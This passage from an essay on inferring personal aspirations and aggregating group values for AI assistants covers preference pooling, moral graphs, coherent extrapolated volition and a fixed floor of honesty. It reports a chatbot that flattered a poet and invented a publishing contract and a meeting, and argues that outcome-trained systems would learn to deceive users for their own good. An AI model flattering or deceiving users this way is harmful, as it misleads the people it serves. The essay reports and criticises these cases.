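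On many evenings, the choice between these targets won't matter, because a good short story might suit all four. They lead to different recommendations when Ruth loses interest in novels or has to choose between an expensive course and a holiday. An assistant that tracks several targets can then at least tell her that they conflict.

### Telling aspiration from a wish, a pose or social pressure

Many people say they would like to be serious readers. Some have only a wish, and would accept a love of books if it cost them nothing. Others want to look well read, or are giving in to a parent or friend. All of them may type the same sentence to an assistant, so the evidence has to come from what else they do. Four kinds of behaviour seem promising:

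| Sign | Example | Another explanation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort at a cost | Ruth gives up a free evening to read | She wants to impress someone | Proposed only |
| Practice despite failure | She abandons a novel and starts another | She has already paid for the course | Used as a clue in simulations |
| Requests for teaching or correction | She asks what she missed in a chapter | She has an exam | Proposed only |
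| Commitments that bind later choices | She blocks clips after nine o'clock | A friend talked her into it | Tested for screen time |

The best evidence comes from the screen-time experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, which showed that people will commit to restricting their later choices for the sake of something they endorse. But cutting down on screen time is probably an unmet ideal for most of them, since they already know what they would gain. The experiment doesn't show whether commitments can identify someone who is learning to value something new.

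A commitment can also express a value the person expects to lose. Pettigrew describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his payments to charity once he retires. The decision is binding, and Fernando wants to accept now, although he knows when he retires he'll prefer to leave the money to his children. He would be protecting his present values against his future ones. If Ruth pays for a year of classes because she hopes they will change her, she is doing roughly the opposite. To tell these commitments apart, the assistant would have to ask what each person expects to want later.

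VitaBench 2.0 uses simulated histories in which repeated attempts at something new are one sign of changing preferences. A model that recognises this sign has learned how those simulated users behave, but real people might keep trying for other reasons, such as stubbornness or boredom.

The kind of help someone asks for may also be evidence of the values they are trying to acquire. In *Against Advice*, Callard distinguishes instructions, which help people get something they already value, from coaching, which makes them better at valuing. Ruth is asking for instructions when she writes "Where can I download *Middlemarch*?" Writing "I found this chapter dull, so what am I missing?" is closer to a request for coaching, and suggests that she thinks her own response is inadequate. Callard says that coaching depends on a shared history, because the coach has to know the learner's weaknesses and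 strengths. An assistant might gain some of that knowledge over months of conversation. However, the essay is about how to help people, and it offers no evidence that such requests identify aspirants.

The difference between Brad and Jane suggests a more direct test. The assistant could offer Ruth a summary that would let her talk about a novel at her book club without reading it. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of aspirants and 20 percent of people who only want to look well read would turn it down. A refusal would then multiply the odds that Ruth is an aspirant by four, and an acceptance would divide them by four. Three refusals would multiply the odds by 64 if they were independent, but they would probably not be. If the other members could see who used the summary, someone keeping up a pose would refuse it every time, so the test would work better in private.

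Nobody seems to have checked such signs against an independent measure of aspiration, and it is hard to see what that measure would be. Following people for years would show who ends up loving books, but not who had been working to love them, since some aspirants fail and Brad might come to love music by accident.

### Whether there is anything to identify

In the dice example at the start, each die had a definite face, even though the listener knew only the total. The kind of reader Ruth aspires to become may not yet be definite. Everything she has said, done and thought so far might be compatible with several kinds, and which one she becomes may depend on the books and people she happens to come across. If so, even unlimited data about her present state could not show which kind she will become, because that is not yet determined.

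Callard can reply that the value of literature is real whether or not Ruth grasps it, so she has something to learn about. This reply works better for literature than for pursuits whose value people dispute. It also explains little about how Ruth in particular will come to value books. Wolfson warns that an aspirant may reach the end and find nothing there, and suggests that this happened with Callard's own theory.

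The objection is strongest against systems that report a finished ideal, such as "Ruth values literary fiction", and much weaker against estimates of what she is trying to do now. Katsafanas observes that people often act with only a rough idea of their goals. Someone arguing with a friend may know that they are arguing without seeing that jealousy is the reason. Similarly, "Ruth is trying to find out what people get from novels" can be true even if nobody could say what she will find.

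### Estimates that create what they report

Suppose an assistant randomly labels 100 users "aspiring readers" and 100 others "aspiring cooks". It then encourages each group to take up the matching activity, and 60 percent of each group does so and comes to enjoy it. A developer who checked the labels a year later would find them 60 percent accurate, even though they contained no information about the users when they were assigned.

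The developer could detect this by labeling everyone but acting on the labels for only a random half. In the other half, labels that reflected real aspirations would still predict who starts reading, while random labels would not. This test would show whether the estimate contained information to begin with, but not whether the changes in the first half were good for people.

Asking users whether they are glad of the change doesn't settle that either. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she'll probably love the child so much that she wouldn't swap that child for any other. She would then be sincerely glad she hadn't waited, but that is a poor reason not to wait, because her gladness would result from the choice it seems to justify.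 A user who has become a keen cook at an assistant's suggestion may be glad in the same way.

Ji describes the danger using a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person opts when she faces a life-changing choice and takes it up as her own. She converts when something overrides her agency and moves her to new values. She drifts when she makes a series of small decisions without noticing that they commit her to a different life. Ji argues that AI systems can make people convert or drift while they feel that they are opting. Here, a person converts by adopting a future shaped by the system before she has had enough chance to test, revise or contest it.

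Ji's most striking case is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, promised him a publishing contract worth 100,000 yuan and told him where to meet an agent. It had invented both the contract and the meeting. He eventually took a train to the company's office with more than 500 printed pages of chat. Ji calls this an extreme case, and the harm came partly from falsehoods. But the guard was writing poems before the chatbot praised them, so the case also shows how a system can encourage an aspiration someone already has with false promises about where it will lead.

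### Searches that end too early

An assistant can also narrow a person's aspiration while it is still forming. Suppose the assistant estimates a 50 percent chance that Ruth will come to love novels most, a 30 percent chance for poetry and a 20 percent chance for history. If it recommends only novels, her record will accumulate evidence about novels and none about poetry or history. Once she likes novels well enough, neither she nor the assistant has a reason to keep looking, and she never finds out whether she would have loved poetry more.

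*Aspirational Affordances of AI* (Fazelpour and Magnani, 2025) analyses this kind of influence more generally. An aspirational affordance is the way a shared concept, image or story makes some futures easier to imagine and pursue, and others harder. Novels, films and advertisements have always had such effects, but the paper gives three reasons to examine AI systems especially closely. AI systems make personalised suggestions in private conversations, where nobody else can question them. AI is also changing the industries that produce other stories and images. Finally, a few companies control the main systems, so the same narrow set of futures could reach very large numbers of people.

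They call the resulting damage aspirational harm: AI distorts or reduces the concepts and stories available to people, who then struggle to imagine possibilities that matter to them. They don't claim that the effect is automatic. For example, a college advertisement may offer a fulfilling career, but whether someone takes up that aspiration depends on their education, finances and social support. Ji similarly argues that the risk is unequal. A well-supported student can compare an AI system's career advice with other people's, while someone with few trusted guides may rely mainly on the system to imagine their future.

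Both papers make a plausible case, but they rely on conceptual argument and selected examples and don't measure how often AI systems narrow what people aspire to. Teng and colleagues found that short chatbot conversations shifted moral ratings for at least two weeks, which gives some reason to take the concern seriously, though their experiment didn't study aspirations. AI systems can also widen a person's search, as when Netflix and Spotify recommendations helped Ellie House recognise something about herself that she had not thought to look for.

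### Helping without knowing the end

Ji accepts that teachers, families, markets and stories always shape what people aspire to, but objects to AI systems that turn a slow, revisable process into a quick, confident plan. Ji proposes, among other things, that systems state which values a recommendation assumes and what they cannot determine, keep alternatives visible before a person makes an irreversible commitment, and help people return to paths they abandoned on a system's advice. For Ruth, this could mean a reading plan that includes some poetry and history, is labelled as a guess, and is reviewed every two months.

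Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider how to help someone whose values change through drift, deliberate effort or transformation. Appealing to informed preferences doesn't solve the problem, because the later values need not be any better informed than the earlier ones. Serving only current preferences risks shifting them in undesirable ways. Weighting past, present and future selves still leaves the problem of choosing the weights, and they say it also ignores what makes someone a single person. Pettigrew accepts that consequence in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, where he says that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values when facing such decisions.

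Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving up preferences as the target and asking how a good assistant would behave. A good assistant doesn't claim to be certain about what a person values or pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard. It helps the person make an informed choice and lets their values grow through exploration, reflection, effort or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. Developers could train a system on people's judgements of good assistance and have it learn each user's preferences separately.

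This approach makes the missing end point less of a problem, since an assistant can help Ruth compare two translations or understand a difficult chapter without knowing what kind of reader she will become. It still needs normative assumptions. The proposal allows values to change only in "normatively acceptable" ways, and somebody has to decide whether a daily reminder to read is encouragement or manipulation. Ruth's own view matters, but the reminders may have influenced it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society has to decide collectively what counts as good assistance, which requires a way to find out what a group values.

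## Estimating what a group values and aspires to

A population prior uses other people's data to improve the estimate for one user, but a developer who trains a single system for everybody has to estimate the group's values. The usual method pools all the comparisons and fits one Bradley-Terry model, which treats disagreement between people as noise around a shared set of values. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that even if each person's choices fit a Bradley-Terry model, the group's choices may not.

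### Pooling as a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the pooled model ranks options by Borda count when data is unlimited and every pair of options appears equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. At the best fit, the model's scores must predict each option's actual total number of wins. Options with higher scores have more predicted wins, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by total wins.

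Suppose the ten members of Ruth's book club all have to read the same book. Six prefer a novel to a memoir and the memoir to a poetry collection. The other four prefer the memoir to the poetry and the poetry to the novel. Each member always picks the book they value more. Here are two sets of values that fit these choices:

| | Novel | Memoir | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |
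| **If the six care more:** value to each of the six | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Value to each of the four | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average value | 6.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| **If the four care more:** value to each of the six | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Value to each of the four | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Average value | 3.0 | 6.4 | 2.0 |

The pooled model ranks the memoir first because the memoir wins all of its comparisons with the poetry, although it wins only 40 percent of its comparisons with the novel. The model predicts that the memoir will beat the novel 58 percent of the time.

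If the six care more, the novel has the highest average value, and a majority also prefers it to each of the other books. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that standard preference learning can miss an option like this, which a majority prefers to every alternative. If the four care more, the memoir has the highest average value. The members give the same answers in both cases, so no method that uses only these comparisons can choose the right book in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons cannot identify the ranking by average utility in general, although pooling recovers it when disagreement affects every option in the same random way.

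The memoir's lead also depends on the poetry being an option, though nobody ranks the poetry first. Without it, the novel would beat the memoir by six votes to four, so whoever draws up the list of options can change the result. The members can also change it by misreporting their preferences. If the six who prefer the novel pretended to prefer the poetry to the memoir, the memoir's share of wins would fall to 40 percent and the novel would come first.

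In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, an assistant helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. A pooled model learns to mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but harms the poorer ones a great deal. Averaging utility across users would give that harm its full weight, but it would also give the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be dangerous.

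One proposed method estimates a range of scores for each response, to reveal where people disagree. It was tested on a dataset in which half of the judgements were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. An ordinary model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher for 25 percent of prompts designed to elicit one. Ranking responses by the bottom of their estimated range cut this to 13 percent, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness judgements fell from 68 to 66 percent. Such a rule gives great weight to whoever objects most, which suits dangerous instructions better than low-stakes matters of taste.

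### How many answers each person must give

Real people are less consistent than the club members, and this can help under the Boltzmann rule, because a person's repeated answers reveal how strongly they feel. One answer from each person doesn't reveal this, however many people take part. Suppose 30 percent of users value response A one unit more than response B, and the rest value B 0.2 units more than A. With β = 5, the first group picks A 99 percent of the time and the second group 27 percent. On average, users value A 0.16 units more than B, but they choose A in only 49 percent of the comparisons.

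*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how bad this can get. At β = 5, its bound implies that any method limited to one comparison per user will achieve at most about 40 percent of the best possible average utility for some populations. When β is large, the worst case for standard pooling is at least about twice as bad. It can be far worse when training must also keep the system close to its original behaviour, as it usually must. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative method, looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average, and its worst case is about as good as the bound allows.

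Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many answers would repair the problem. Let p be the probability that a user picks A over B on a given task, and q = 1 − p. The user's difference in utility is then

(1/β) × ln(p/q) = (1/β) × [(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …]

One comparison per user reveals the group's average p. Two also reveal the average p², which is how often users pick A both times. Each further comparison adds another term of the series, and the remaining terms shrink exponentially. In the example where 30 percent of users favour A, an estimate from four comparisons per user would still put B slightly ahead, however many users took part, while an estimate from five would put A ahead.

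The number of repeats therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that the ranking method has to detect. Halving Δ adds a fixed number of repeats per user and task, although it also requires about four times as many users and tasks. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth. The obvious method, which estimates each user's utilities within their allowed range and averages them, can need repeats in proportion to 1/Δ². Another of their methods randomizes the number of repeats and used between 1 and 2.24 on average in simulations.

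Existing data lack the repeats of the same comparison on the same task that the theory requires. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI systems, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. That averages fewer than three votes per user. The method in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) requires fewer answers from each person because it assumes that a few hidden features of the options explain everyone's preferences.

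Repeats help only if the answers are independent. If the club's assistant asked Ruth the same question five times in a row, she would probably remember her first answer and repeat it. The method also assumes that β is known and the same for everybody. Repeating questions can't test this assumption, because choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the difference in utility.

### Three kinds of group ideal

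Average utility describes what the members want now. Their aspirations as a club could mean at least three things, each of which requires different questions.

The assistant could ask each member privately what they would like the club to become, and summarise the answers. Suppose half want to read long Russian novels and half want to read short books from many countries. Summarising this as "ambitious reading" would cover both ideals but wouldn't help anyone choose a book, and a compromise on medium-length Russian books wouldn't match either ideal.

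The members could instead discuss their ideals and jointly affirm some. An ideal they affirm has some authority as the club's own, though quiet members may have gone along with it to avoid an argument. Vague statements are also easy to agree on. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, criticise an exercise in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. The results included the statements that the AI should be fun and that it should always do the right thing.

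Klingefjord and colleagues prefer to ask which values people judge wiser than others. This can identify an ideal that few members of the group held at first. They argue that averaging values, or choosing the ones with the broadest support, ignores what people learn about what matters to them as they face new situations.

Any of these methods can fail if people use the same word for different things. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and no other value reached a quarter. Most people who asked for truthfulness used words such as "factual" or "accurate" without explaining them. Those who did explain wanted different things:

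- Some wanted all sides of a question, so that they could form their own opinion.
- Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts.
- A smaller group mentioned scientific methods, peer review or fact-checking.
- Some wanted facts that were unpopular or politically incorrect.

All of these people asked for the truth, but a system that defers to experts would satisfy some of them and annoy others. Other requests conflicted openly. Of the 15 percent who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57 percent wanted it to and 33 percent did not.

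The answers averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. The 51 percent of people who didn't mention truthfulness may still care about it. Two people who coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The answers come from PRISM, the dataset in which Eldagla and colleagues found almost no benefit from personal reward weights. People whose comparisons look similar can evidently still ask for different things in their own words.

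### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues try to get behind such words by asking people what they pay attention to when they choose. They tested the method on 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one from somebody asking what weapons the rioters of January 6, 2021 had used. The process then had four steps:

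1. **Interview.** A chatbot running on GPT-4 asked what an AI system should consider in its answer. If a participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves, or about somebody they admired.
2. **Value card.** The chatbot turned the answers into a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. It left out purely practical criteria. When choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a friend, for example, whether it is open is practical, but whether it allows an intimate conversation reflects a value.
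3. **Judgement.** GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three of these and said whether the person in each had become wiser. A wiser value is one that clarifies what mattered about the old value, or balances it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old one.
4. **Graph.** When a majority agreed that a move was wiser in a given context, an arrow joined the two values. PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, then ranked the values.

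PageRank gives more weight to an arrow if it comes from a highly ranked value. Suppose Ruth's club judges "read whatever holds your attention" wiser than "finish every book you start", and "give a difficult book a fair trial" wiser than either. If many members compared the first two values but only a few compared either with the third, a count of votes might rank reading whatever holds your attention highest. PageRank would rank the fair trial highest, because an arrow leads to it from a value that already has strong support.

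The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 percent of them ended up with a value card. Afterwards, 89 percent said the process had represented them well, and 89 percent thought their value had a fair place in the graph. The arrows formed only one small cycle, a loop in which each value is supposedly wiser than the one before it. But 85 values make 3,570 possible pairs, so most pairs had no arrow that could contradict the others.

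Klingefjord and colleagues also report that the method identified expertise without anyone specifying in advance who the experts were. They found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This result is encouraging but limited, since it covers only one value on one question.

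The biggest weakness is that GPT-4 wrote each story to make the move look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Showing other participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite move would test this. If people approved of both moves, the arrows would mostly reflect the storytelling. A majority also decides each arrow, so the graph would omit the view of a minority who saw the move as a loss. Even without these problems, treating what people judge wiser as what they should aspire to would require a normative assumption.

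*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) later used the moral graph as an example in a broader proposal for giving AI and institutions richer models of value. Klingefjord, in *Wise AI*, raised $5,550 for the next step of generating synthetic data and training an open model. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* is an open model trained on synthetic conversations about values.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

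A moral graph extrapolates people's values one step at a time, and people can check each step. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would instead have an AI system extrapolate all the way to what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. The system would act on those wishes where they converge.

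The proposal is therefore useful only if people's extrapolated wishes converge enough. Suppose that, with more knowledge and experience, half of Ruth's club would love novels most and the other half would love films most. They might all agree that everyone should have time for art, but their extrapolated wishes would not settle whether the town should build a library or a cinema. If people disagreed like this on most important questions, the system would have little to act on.

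Records of what people do now could not show how much their values would converge. As with Ruth alone, the result may depend on chance encounters, and also on who influences whom while the group grows "further together". Two extrapolations could start with the same people, have them learn things in different but equally reasonable orders, and arrive at different values. Choosing between them would require a normative assumption about which kind of growth counts.

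Yudkowsky leaves part of this choice to the people concerned by defining the extrapolation as the one they would themselves wish for. But they may disagree about that too. One member of the club might want her religious upbringing to guide the process, while another might want the process to correct for his. Klingefjord and colleagues object, more practically, that the proposal treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI system has to simulate. They would rather write down what people care about now, so that others can inspect it.

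### A fixed floor

In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that aggregated preferences are the wrong target because people often prefer things that damage their own societies. They want every AI system to meet a fixed minimum, or "floor". Competence is the goal, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how a system may pursue it. By lawfulness, they mean supporting rules that apply predictably to everyone, which doesn't require obeying every law.

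Kazeev and Phan argue that honesty has to be a limit rather than one goal among several, because lies can lead to good outcomes. Exaggerating how well a treatment works may persuade a patient to keep taking it, so a system that learned only from outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good. Within such limits, Kazeev and Phan welcome differences in matters such as language and etiquette, and in trade-offs such as economic growth against conservation.

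Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite surveys in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting jobs through personal connections was common, but people can say this without approving of the practice. They also cite estimates that about 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while about 30 percent of adults think physical punishment is necessary. Many parents may therefore discipline their children in ways they don't endorse, and a system that learned what people endorse might already discourage violent discipline.

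Other examples are harder to explain away, such as the large majorities in many countries who reject same-sex relationships. A system that followed local values would have to accommodate that view. But it isn't obvious which part of the floor rules it out, since an assistant could be competent, accurate, honest and lawful while treating same-sex couples as inferior. The floor may need more values to exclude everything that Kazeev and Phan want to exclude.

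Kazeev and Phan consider the objection that the floor is itself a product of Western culture. They accept that it comes from a tradition, but reply that each part can be checked against something other than popularity. For instance, accuracy can be checked against facts, and the competence of advice against its results. This is a good reply for simple factual claims but less convincing for competence, because somebody has to choose which results count. They leave that choice to the user's goals, which brings back the problem of finding out what the user values.

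They also describe the floor as what people aspire to in an AI system. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found requests for truthfulness, which give this view some support, but the people who made them disagreed about what truthfulness requires.

Kazeev and Phan reject coherent extrapolated volition as the final authority for a similar reason. If idealised humanity approved of a well-meant deception, a system that followed its wishes would deceive people, whereas the floor would still forbid it. A fixed floor also wouldn't change with society's norms. That is an advantage if the norms are getting worse, but if people came to understand honesty or fairness better, someone would have to revise the floor. Kazeev and Phan propose publishing it in numbered versions that anyone can challenge.

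Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* for the pluralist view that people should choose their own ideals, though they aren't replying directly to Kazeev and Phan. They want AI systems to help people flourish, but warn that this becomes paternalism if a system has hidden ideals and steers people towards them. They want users and communities to decide what a system helps them pursue, with many centres of oversight instead of one. They also want systems to remain safe and don't think a system should satisfy every preference, so they too accept limits. Their disagreement with Kazeev and Phan is mostly about how much a user can authorise.

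Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to praise her first essay on *Middlemarch* more than it deserves, because she knows that praise keeps her reading. The floor forbids this because the assistant would be asserting something it represents as false. Laukkonen and colleagues would let users authorise a system to align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, and Ruth's request comes close to that. In practice, the assistant could probably satisfy both views by focusing on the best paragraph, unless the essay had no good ones.
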